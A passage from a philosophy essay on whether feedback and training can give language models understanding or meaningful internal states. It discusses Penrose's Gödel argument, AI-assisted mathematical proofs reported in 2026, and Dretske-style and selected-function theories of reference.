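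McDowell firmly opposes reducing reasons to causes, but he gives training an essential role. He would add that training works only on creatures with the right potential, which human infants have and kittens lack. He says little about what that potential consists of, so we can't tell from his view whether an artificial learner could have it. One could object that a language model gets the tradition without the upbringing, since it takes in a vast body of human reasoning without growing up among people who look after it. But anyone who makes this objection needs to explain what growing up contributes to understanding, beyond the fact that humans learn this way.

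The philosopher of education Michael Luntley thinks Wittgenstein's readers have greatly overstated what training can do. In *Learning, Empowerment and Judgement* (2007), he argues against the idea that there are two ways to learn, one in which a pupil passively acquires habits and another in which the pupil reasons. In his view, training can teach a pupil only if the pupil is reasoning, at least in a rudimentary way.

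Suppose a parent holds up a red ball and says "red". The child has to take the word to be about the colour, though it could be about the shape, the toy or the parent's wish to play. Correcting the child afterwards helps only if the child connects the correction with the right feature of what it did. A learner that can do this already treats some things as relevant and others as irrelevant, which Luntley sees as a basic form of judgement. So training refines an understanding that is already there rather than creating one.

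This is the strongest support for the thesis in the dispute over children, but it doesn't follow that the learner must begin with understanding. The child needs some tendency to attend to colours and to generalise from one red thing to another, which pigeons also have. Luntley's conclusion is true partly by definition if we call this tendency a form of judgement, and if we call it a mere disposition, more of the child's understanding has to come from training.

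If every lesson requires earlier understanding, as Luntley argues, then either the chain of earlier understanding never ends or some understanding arises without a lesson. Luntley can say that infants are born with this first understanding, or that it develops as their brains mature. That would make it a product of evolution, in which variation and differential survival shaped brains over many generations. A defender of the thesis could accept this and deny that evolution counts as feedback. But the defender would then be using "feedback" in an oddly broader sense when claiming that no amount of feedback or *optimisation* could produce understanding in a machine.

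## The argument that mathematical understanding cannot be computed or trained

Some defenders of the thesis argue from mathematical theorems about what no mechanical procedure can do, hoping to make a stronger case than thought experiments about rooms, octopuses and parrots. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the most famous of these, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to argue that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and in the later book he extended it to machines that learn.

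### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can apply the rules and, given unlimited time, print every theorem of the system. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and includes elementary arithmetic, it can't prove some true statements about numbers.

Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. This let him write an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system doesn't prove G. If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

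Adding G as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

### From the theorem to the mind

Penrose prefers a version about computations that never stop. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and anyone can see why. Suppose that a procedure called A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing such things. We give A the number of a program and an input, and A stops only if it has established that this program would run for ever on this input. A may fail to settle some cases, but it must be *sound*, meaning that it never gets one wrong. The argument then runs as follows:

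1. Number all the programs that take a single number as input.
2. Ask A about program *n* running on input *n*. This is itself a computation that depends on a single number, so it is somewhere on the list. Call it program *k*.
3. Now ask A about program *k* running on input *k*. A's work on this question is the very computation it is being asked about.
4. If A stopped, it would have established that this computation never stops, which would be false. A is sound, so A never stops.
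5. Therefore program *k* never stops on input *k*. We have just seen that this is true, but A can't establish it.

A was supposed to contain all our methods, but we have seen something that it misses. Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't find truths by following a procedure that they could know to be sound. They might still follow an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they could never recognise as sound. He spends much of *Shadows of the Mind* arguing that both are unbelievable, and infers that understanding depends on something in the physics of the brain that no computation can reproduce.

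### Robots taught by people

To the objection that A is a fixed procedure whereas a learner changes, Penrose replies that the rules for changing are fixed in advance, like the instructions for correcting the numbers in the learning version of the Chinese room. He imagines robots that learn mathematics from experience and from human teachers who correct them. An opponent who thinks that people are computational must accept that a computer could also simulate the teachers and the rest of the robots' surroundings. The robots' entire education would then be a single computation, and a computation could also generate the list of everything they will ever assert with complete confidence.

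Now suppose the robots find out which mechanisms, M, built and trained them. They consider all the arithmetical statements they would confidently assert on the assumption that M produced the robots. They trust their own confident assertions, so they judge all these statements true and infer that the Gödel sentence for the set is also true. But they inferred this by assuming M, so the sentence should already be in the set, and by Gödel's theorem it can't be. Penrose concludes that no such M could produce robots with a mathematician's understanding.

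Penrose is entitled to treat a network that has finished training as a computation, because it received only finitely many corrections, and a programmer could write any finite list of them into a program as data. This holds even if he is right about people, so that real teachers are not computational and their corrections could bring in something that a computation lacks. The weak point in his argument is the robots' trust in themselves.

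### Whether we can know that we are sound

Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* a system is sound, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that conditional too. To go further than the machine and conclude that the sentence is true, we have to know that the system is sound. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* defends the argument but accepts that it rests on strong assumptions about ideal human insight, which a mechanist can reject.

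Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are sound. But a procedure that captured everything mathematicians can do would be vastly more complicated, and feeling certain that it was sound would not be enough to establish that it was. The second volume of Gottlob Frege's major work on the foundations of arithmetic was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell showed him that one of its axioms led to a contradiction.

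Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their reasoning isn't sound. Penrose answers that they can recognise and correct their errors on reflection. They can correct many errors this way, but that doesn't guarantee that their corrected beliefs contain no falsehoods. Alan Turing said in 1947 that theorems of this kind don't determine how much intelligence a machine could show if it isn't claimed to be infallible. His point applies to trained networks, which aren't claimed to be infallible either.

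The argument also works only if we know *which* procedure we are. Nobody can write down the Gödel sentence of an unknown program, let alone see that it is true. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a person could therefore be a machine without being able to discover which one. Penrose partly answers this with his robots, because the rules for training a mind might be short enough to understand even if the finished mind is not. I don't find this answer sufficient, because a student can know every detail of her mathematical education without knowing that everything she learned from it is true.

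In 1995 David Chalmers argued that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction, even without assuming that the mind is computable. An informal version of his argument uses a mathematician called Ada and the sentence "Ada will never accept this sentence with complete confidence." If Ada accepted it, it would be false. So if everything she accepts is true, she never accepts it, and the sentence is true. But if she *knows* that everything she accepts is true, she can follow this reasoning herself and accept the sentence, which makes it false. A defender of Penrose can avoid this by limiting the assumption to statements of arithmetic, since Ada's sentence isn't one unless her beliefs are computable. Even so, the example makes it much less natural to assume that anyone could know their own reasoning is sound.

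Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or it can never solve certain problems about numbers. He favoured the first option, but he didn't think his theorem proved it.

### A claimed limit that retraining cannot lift

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (September 2026), Buono applies Gödel's method to "finite syntactic systems", which have finitely many symbols, rules and starting statements, and counts language models among them. Buono argues that every such system, if it is consistent and sufficiently expressive, has at least one theorem that it can't produce by itself, namely the one that states the system's limits. On this argument, retraining makes a new system, which has a new theorem that it can't produce by itself.

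Buono starts with expressions that a system's rules can't change. For example, the rules 0 + *x* → *x* and *s*(*x*) + *y* → *s*(*x* + *y*), where *s* means "the next number after", give the sum of any two particular numbers. But they don't change *a* + *b* if *a* and *b* are unfamiliar symbols, so they can't turn it into *b* + *a*, although the two are always equal. Buono argues that the system can't derive that it contains such expressions, because its rules operate on expressions and not on the rules themselves. Gödel's method then turns this limit into a sentence about its own unprovability.

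The proof contains at least two errors. One is Buono's claim that a computer can always decide whether a statement is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. If the statement isn't derivable, the computer may keep listing forever without finding out. This error matters little, because Gödel's theorem doesn't need such a test.

The other error undermines the main claim. Buono argues that a system able to derive its own limits would have to contain a representation of itself, and that this would require an infinite hierarchy of levels, so the system couldn't be finite. But programmers write finite programs that print their own source code, and Gödel's code numbers, which Buono also uses, let a finite system describe itself. A system that can do enough arithmetic can go through the codes of its own rules and prove that none of them applies to a certain symbol. It can also prove that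 if it is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence.

Even with these errors removed, Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent, sufficiently strong system that retraining could produce. But the unprovable sentence can differ from system to system, and a later system can prove a sentence that an earlier one couldn't. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The theorem therefore doesn't identify any one truth that training could never reach.

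Buono also doesn't claim to have shown that machines can't understand. Buono says that a system could understand its missing theorem if someone told it, that human reasoning has the same limit if it is a finite system, and that language models may not be expressive enough for the result to apply. As a fallback, Buono combines a language model with a proof checker. That combination can have a Gödel sentence, but so can a person who relies on the same checker.

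### The proofs of 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 refuted a more common view, that a system trained on existing text could never find a deep new proof.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that certain zeros of a function, which govern irregularities in how the prime numbers are spread, all lie on one line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the correct statement and that several independent checkers had accepted it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post on the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently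 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an ironic use of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 nickname for language models.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain yes-or-no questions. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* explains that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the system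 didn't get its answer by repeating the prevailing opinion.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that Alpöge's direction over several months was essential. That is a fair correction to headlines about a machine solving the problem by itself, but human guidance can't explain all the recent results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

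Penrose's argument doesn't rule out any of this. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually find it. Penrose's claim is about the insight by which we see that reasoning is sound, not about which theorems a machine can produce. He could cite Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching an enormous number of positions. Few people concluded that it understood the game. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster making the same comparison about an earlier AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

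But listing every proof would be hopeless in practice. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100. A system that helps find a proof of 17 million lines must be extremely good at telling promising steps from useless ones. Someone who denies that this ability is a form of insight needs a reason, and Gödel's theorem doesn't provide one, because it applies equally to blind and brilliant searches.

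### What mathematicians have found in the proofs

Mathematicians trust the Riemann proof but don't yet understand it well. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last. His first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

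The outline of the announced proof is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the hard part is an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers, which holds throughout ranges from *Y* to *Y*^1.5 for arbitrarily large *Y*. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict that bound, and since the zeros are symmetric about the line, there can't be one to the left either.

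The bound comes from a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For *x* = 1,000,000, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Theta lifts are a standard tool, but Alpöge was astonished by the length of the chain, which he says Claude suggested. If so, the model contributed at least one central idea as well as much routine work.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the crucial bound to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written proof runs to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

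Some of the other proofs have been easier for people to understand. Aaronson wrote in November that human experts had gone through the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and understood it. Outside researchers have re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices. The committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it, which suggests the ideas were less new than the result.

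*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and lose that value when a machine generates them without that understanding. This worry is about what people understand. If nobody can follow a proof, that doesn't show that the system that found it failed to understand it, just as a lecture that baffles its audience doesn't show that the lecturer is confused.

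An AI system's own account of a proof would be better evidence of explanatory understanding, but only if it matches the proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't match the written one. A reader who found the written argument illuminating would have learned little about why the checked Lean proof worked.

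Penrose gives much weight to recognising sound reasoning, so the ability to find faults in an argument also matters. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Penrose could call this more computation without insight, but he would then need some other way to tell when a mathematician who spots a mistake is using insight.

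## The view that feedback is how internal states come to mean something

A line in a proof, unlike a pebble rolling downhill, can be mistaken because it expresses a claim that may be false. Some philosophers think feedback explains this difference. In their view, a state in an animal's brain comes to be about the world, and so can be wrong, because evolution or learning kept it for the information it carried. If they are right, meaning comes from feedback, and the thesis has the order of the two backwards.

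### How a rat can be wrong about a light

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, gave the best-known account of how learning could do this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show how a person's beliefs can explain what they do, even though neuroscience can in principle trace every muscle movement to its physical causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains his answer using the example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a light, a lever and a food dispenser. Pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on.

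1. When the light comes on, it causes some state in the rat's brain. Call this state C. Because C occurs only when the light is on, it *indicates* the light, as smoke indicates fire. So far, C has no effect on the rat's paw.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. Over many trials, C comes to cause the pressing movement.
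4. C gained this control because it indicated the light. A state that came and went regardless of the light would have been a poor guide to when pressing brought food.
5. C now has the *function* of indicating the light. In Dretske's terms it represents the light, and since it also guides what the rat does, it counts as a simple belief. Dretske borrowed the idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer".

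The last step makes error possible. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the trained rat's brain so that C occurs in the dark, and the rat presses the lever. C has then failed at the job it was recruited for, whether or not anybody interprets it, much as a heart fails when it stops pumping. Smoke has no such job, so smoke from a machine at a concert doesn't indicate fire, but it isn't an error either.

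Dretske also distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the system works that way. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. That explains why the door opened, but not why anybody would wire a thermostat to it. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or the friend did it as a joke. In the same way, the light explains why the rat pressed the lever just now, but what C indicated during training explains why reward wired C to pressing rather than to scratching.

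Lockery and Stich found that this account fitted the neuroscience of the 1980s quite well. Researchers knew of brain states that vary reliably with what an animal sees or touches, and they could produce simple movements by stimulating the right place. They knew much less about how reward connects these states to movements. Despite this fit, Lockery and Stich thought the account was a poor model of human thought.

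*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) gives one reason to agree. A person who believes that you have insulted them may shout at you, quietly plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. The belief doesn't control any particular movement as C controls the paw, so it can't have got its meaning because a particular movement was rewarded. Dretske could reply that learning recruits some states for the part they play in many different actions. Ludwig doubts that anything like simple reinforcement could produce such a state.

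Ludwig also noticed a timing problem. C already causes pressing by the time it has the function of indicating the light, so that function can't explain how C came to cause pressing. What C indicated earlier explains that. This is a problem for Dretske's claim that the meaning of a belief explains behaviour. It is less of a problem for the claim that feedback gives states their meaning, which requires events to happen in the order Ludwig describes.

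### Evolution, learning and the parity argument

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts helped past animals survive by pumping. Philosophers call this the selected-effects theory of function, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have used versions of it to explain what mental states are about. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in front of the eye. According to the theory, their function is to detect edges because evolution retained them for doing so. In a well-known illusion, a few notched discs on a page make people see the outline of a triangle that nobody has drawn. The neurons fire although there is no edge, so they misrepresent what is on the page.

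This kind of selection can happen over generations or within a single lifetime. A frog snaps at passing flies because its ancestors got food that way. The rat's response to the light must come from learning, because rats did not evolve with Skinner boxes. Dretske's account of belief centres on learning. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows for both routes and adds a third, in which a behaviour persists because it helps the individual survive.

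In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's approach to language models. We work out what counts as success for an animal by looking at which results made its behaviour persist, and we can do the same for a model by looking at what its training signal reinforced.

If this is legitimate, it supports a parity argument against the thesis. Reward merely adjusted some connections in the rat until it got more food, and evolution merely retained the brains whose owners had more offspring. Human brains are a product of both processes. If people's thoughts are about things despite this history, then a sceptic can't conclude that a network's states mean nothing just because training adjusted some numbers until the scores went up.

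The argument shows only that "it was just trained" is a bad reason for denying that a network's states mean anything. It doesn't establish that any network's states do. A sceptic can point to some other difference, such as experience, or the needs that Jonas thought an organism must have before it can have purposes. Someone who agrees with Searle will reject the comparison itself, since Searle held that brains produce thoughts through their present biology, regardless of their history.

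### What training could make a model's states refer to

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply the idea of selected functions to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They begin by distinguishing five things researchers mean by "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements represented in the same system |
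| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, as the two adjust to each other |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding gets us out of Harnad's dictionary, in which every symbol leads to more symbols. The other kinds connect representations to each other, which doesn't explain how any of them connects to something in the world, such as a dog. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people make with it. They make the same complaint about Harnad's own solution, which seems a little harsh, because his detectors were supposed to respond to real horses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

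Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it the function of doing so.

They think language models easily meet the information requirement, because a model trained on human writing joins the same chains of testimony that let most people think about enriched uranium without having been near any. Williams sees a difficulty, because people constantly use words for things that are nowhere near them. They write about coconuts they ate last year, hope to eat or have invented for a story. The word "coconut" is therefore a much weaker sign of coconuts than smoke is of fire.

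The requirement about function is harder to meet because the standard of success in pretraining concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that further training on human preferences adds a standard that concerns the world. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Some of the model's internal states survive training on these choices because they carry information about the world, and carrying that information becomes their function. They can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong. When the model invents a fact, a state whose function is to track facts has failed, just as C failed when it occurred in the dark.

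On this account, putting a language model in a robot does not always give the model's states new meaning. In SayCan, a language model breaks spoken requests into steps, and separate software moves the robot. The developers did not retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its states gain no new meaning from the body. The developers of another system, RT-2, did train a model to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal, and that training plausibly gives its states new functions. People have long argued about whether putting a computer in a robot would help it understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask whether the results of the robot's actions change the states that guide it.

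### When the capital moves

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anybody has heard. If a language model completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", has it made a mistake?

According to Williams, whether "Warsaw" is an error depends on how the model's developers trained it. If they only pretrained it, its task is to produce likely text, and "Warsaw" succeeds because it is still what most people would write. But if human raters have also marked down false answers because they were false, then truth has helped to shape what the model does, and "Warsaw" is an error. So two models could give the same answer and only one of them succeed at its task.

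Coelho Mollo and Millière are more open to the idea that pretraining can be enough, at least in limited areas. There are many more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. They find this most plausible for records of board games, where strict rules determine what can come next.

Williams agrees that a pretrained model might work out what is true as a step in producing a likely sentence. If it is asked to continue an essay by somebody who is bad at geography, it might first identify the right capital and then replace it with a wrong one. Or it might rely only on which words usually go together.

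Williams proposes testing this with cases where the two possibilities diverge. Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers may well mention the country more often with Sydney. Researchers could alter the model's internal arrangement of countries and cities to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which change helps more. A change helps a model that has only been through pretraining if it makes the predicted text more probable, and helps a model that has also learned from ratings if it makes the answers more accurate.

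One experiment came close to this. Researchers shifted two models' internal activity away from a city's real position on the map, and the models got worse at naming the country it was in. But Williams points out that the researchers didn't compare this decline with the effect of disrupting word associations. They also graded the answers for truth, although both models had only been pretrained.

Ludwig found it hard to see how simple reinforcement could produce an internal state with a general role, and another experiment that Williams describes bears on this doubt. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found a step in some models that changes the internal activity for "Poland" into activity that produces "Warsaw". When they added the same change to the activity for "China", the model's answer moved towards "Beijing", and for "Somalia" it moved towards "Mogadishu". The change had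 no effect in 37% of cases, and often only made the right city more likely. Still, the step works across many different questions, and it came from training on a single, simple signal. The experiment doesn't show that the step is about capitals rather than about words for capitals.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning on ratings were what made a model's states about the world, because fine-tuning is a relatively minor procedure and pretrained models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's states can have meaning whether or not the system is impressive, since some very simple animals have states that are about things. This reply is fair, but it has strange consequences. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned successor could answer a question about Warsaw in the same words, using nearly the same internal activity,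 and only the successor's activity might be about a city.

### Paris, France and Paris, Texas

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of this approach but thinks it pictures reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. When someone hears the word "Paris", they may think of the Eiffel Tower, a school trip, the Olympics or the terrorist attacks of 2015, but the word refers to none of these. Rhee argues that people count as referring to Paris because of what they can do with the word. They can tell the French city from Paris, Texas, accept correction if they call it the capital of Germany, and keep track of it through a long conversation. He calls this organised set of abilities a *referential profile*.

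He adds that nobody can inspect another person's mental image of Paris. We judge whether other people are referring to Paris by how they use and correct the word, and we can inspect a model's use of a word in the same way.

Rhee describes how a model could acquire a profile of Paris. People deal with the city and write about it, their writing becomes training data, and training turns the recurring patterns into numbers, called parameters, that affect what the model writes next. The profile is spread over many parameters, with no single number standing for Paris, and the surrounding text determines which part of the profile affects the output. For example, "The Louvre is located in" should activate associations with the city's museums, while associations with the French capital should not influence what the model writes about "Paris, Texas".

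Rhee thinks any reference a model has is derivative, since it depends on people who have dealt with the world directly. He doesn't think it amounts to human reference or to understanding. His account explains how a model keeps two places named Paris apart, which a causal chain leading back to Paris doesn't explain. But someone could grant that a model has this ability while denying that its states are about either place.

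### Flies and small dark moving things

Most of the small dark things that fly past a frog are insects it can eat. When one appears, a state in the frog's brain sets off its tongue. This state could be about flies, or about small dark moving things. If somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, it has made a mistake only if the state is about flies.

Williams, following Shea, says that the frog has made a mistake. Snapping lasted because the things it caught were nutritious, and snapping at specks of soot would never have fed frogs. This is a good reason to reject "small dark thing" as the meaning of the frog's state, but it doesn't help us choose between "fly", "insect" and "food", because every successful snap caught all three. Even people who agree that selection fixes meaning disagree about the frog. Millikan holds that its state is about food, because the rest of the frog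 can use the state only if food is there. Neander holds that it is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's detector evolved to respond to such things.

*Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) finds the same problem in Dretske's rat. When the experimenter closes one switch, the light comes on and a second switch closes, connecting the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed and that pressing the lever will bring food. Stich could find nothing in the idea of a function that would settle which of these C has the function of indicating.

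In another of Stich's examples, a bird eats a foul-tasting monarch butterfly and learns to avoid others. Viceroy butterflies look just like monarchs but, in Stich's telling, don't store the foul-tasting substance. The bird's state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and "monarch or viceroy" where both are common. Viceroys gradually get rarer between these regions, and there is no principled place to draw a line. So if a bird in the middle avoids one of the few viceroys there, it may be impossible to say whether the bird has made a mistake.

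This resembles Kripke's problem about quaddition. An experimenter could unscrew the bulb and see whether the rat still presses when the switches are closed, but here too, new trials can rule out only some of the alternatives.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't worry much about this. They regard theories of meaning as scientific theories that help explain behaviour, and think it is a mistake to demand one exact meaning for every state. That seems reasonable for frogs. Nothing a frog does depends on whether its state means "fly" or "food", so there may be no more exact meaning to find. Their answer is less satisfying for a language model, which can explain how flies differ from food. If its states have meanings as precise as its sentences suggest, a history of rewards is unlikely to account for all of that precision, and some of it would have to come from how the states relate to one another.

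### Rewarding what looks true

Ratings cause a similar problem. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges choose the truer answer, but real raters can only choose the answer that seems truer to them. Suppose most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training then makes the model more likely to say so. A state that tracked the raters' opinions would earn more reward on that question than a state that tracked capitals, and the same reward on questions where the raters are right. This might suggest that the function of the model's states is to track what raters believe.

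A defender can reply that the truth often explains what raters believe. Raters approve of "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital and they learned this from maps and teachers. If the capital had been Kraków, they would have approved of "Kraków". The truth is therefore one cause of the reward, just as nutrition was one cause of the frog's habit. Animals also learn from imperfect signals. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy, and few philosophers conclude from this that a rat's states are never about food.

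This reply works only where raters know the subject or can look it up. When they can't follow a long argument and choose the more confident answer, the truth has little effect on their ratings. On the selected-effects theory, the states that training reinforces in such cases have the function of making answers sound convincing. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the ratings emphasised factual accuracy, but that isn't enough if the raters are mistaken. Their argument therefore works for some topics and not others, even within one model. Automatic checks remove the raters' opinions, but they bring back the problem of the program that stores three Fibonacci numbers and passes every test.

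### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, assembled an exact copy of him out of molecules. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts work on an article. But nothing in his brain was shaped by evolution or learning. If a state's meaning depends on its history, then nothing Swampman says or thinks is about anything. Davidson accepted something close to this conclusion, but many people find it absurd. Ludwig asks us to suppose that somebody, perhaps you, has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by citing their reasons, and the missing past wouldn't seem to matter.

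Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a machine version, in which a network's random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained language model exactly. The two therefore give identical answers to every question. They accept that the untrained network's states refer to nothing, because nothing in its past makes some of its answers successes and others failures. Even brief fine-tuning would start to give those states functions.

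(Copying a trained model is a different matter. The copy has its values because training produced them in the original, so they are there for the same reason.)

It seems odd that a few more rounds of training could turn meaningless answers into meaningful ones when the answers barely change. Someone who finds this unacceptable will say that meaning depends on how a system works now. That would be a serious problem for Dretske, but it wouldn't help a defender of the thesis. If the lucky network's states are meaningful because of their present organisation, then so are the trained network's, which have the same organisation. Feedback produced that organisation in the trained network, so feedback would still be a way to produce meaning, even if it isn't what meaning consists of. A defender of the thesis who appeals to Swampman therefore needs a further argument that present organisation isn't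 enough for meaning either.

### Whose purposes are they?

A red traffic light means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. Philosophers call this derived meaning, as opposed to the original meaning that a person's thoughts seem to have in their own right. The bent strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, but Stich notes that a designer gave it this function. The developers of a chatbot choose to reward honesty and hire people to do the rating, so the meaning of the chatbot's states may also be derived.

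Wojciech Kryszak makes this objection in a comment on a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*. He compares a language model to a PID controller, a common industrial device that holds a quantity such as temperature steady. Engineers adjust the controller until it does what they want. Developers do the same to a language model, with less idea of what each adjustment will do, and in both cases people decide what counts as success.

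But an experimenter also chose the light, the lever and the food for the rat. A handler trains a dog to find explosives by giving it a treat whenever it does. The dog's response to the smell would still be a response to explosives if the handler thought the dog was looking for drugs. So even when a state gets its meaning from lessons that somebody designed, that meaning need not depend on how anybody interprets the state now. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this distinction. In their view, people helped to connect a model's states to the world, but the connection would remain if nobody were left to read the model's answers.

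Kryszak's objection still points to a real difference. The rat was hungry and the dog likes treats, so their trainers used preferences the animals already had. A network's reward is a number its developers decided to increase. Anyone who agrees with Jonas that purposes require needs will think this difference matters more than everything the two cases share.

As Ludwig explains, Dretske held that to want something, in the most basic sense, is to tend to form links between internal states and movements when that thing follows the movements. A network in training tends to strengthen whatever leads to a high score, so by this definition it would want high scores. But that tendency belongs to the training program as much as to the network, and it is gone once the developers stop adjusting the parameters, whereas a rat trained in an experiment still has its appetite afterwards.

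### Having meaningful states without understanding

Even if all these objections fail and some of a language model's states are about Warsaw, it doesn't follow that the model understands anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* says this explicitly. Neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. Dretske's rat has a state about a light but has no idea what light is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference apply to states one at a time, whereas understanding involves many states working together. Someone who understands the sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" can work out that Kraków is not. Someone with explanatory understanding might also be able to explain why governments tend to put their ministries in one city. A system could meet the conditions for a thousand states and be unable to do either.

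It is also unclear what would be doing the understanding. The 2026 blog post notes that many AI systems now combine one or more language models with stored notes, search tools and programs they can run. The states that carry meaning might belong to a single model or to the whole system. Their meanings also need not match ours. Training may lead a model to track features of the world that help it predict text or earn rewards but that no human language has a word for. A user and a model could then agree on every sentence about Warsaw even though the model's states divided the world into categories the user would find alien.

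Wolfgang Stegemann, another commenter on the post, goes further. He writes that a thermometer's reading rises and falls with the temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing, and that adding more causes and effects "changes nothing in principle". But a thermometer has never learned anything, and it has no other states to compare its reading with. The example shows that one reliable correlation isn't understanding, which Dretske would have accepted, but it shows little about a system in which feedback has shaped many states that affect and correct one another.

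## The view that understanding comes in degrees and kinds

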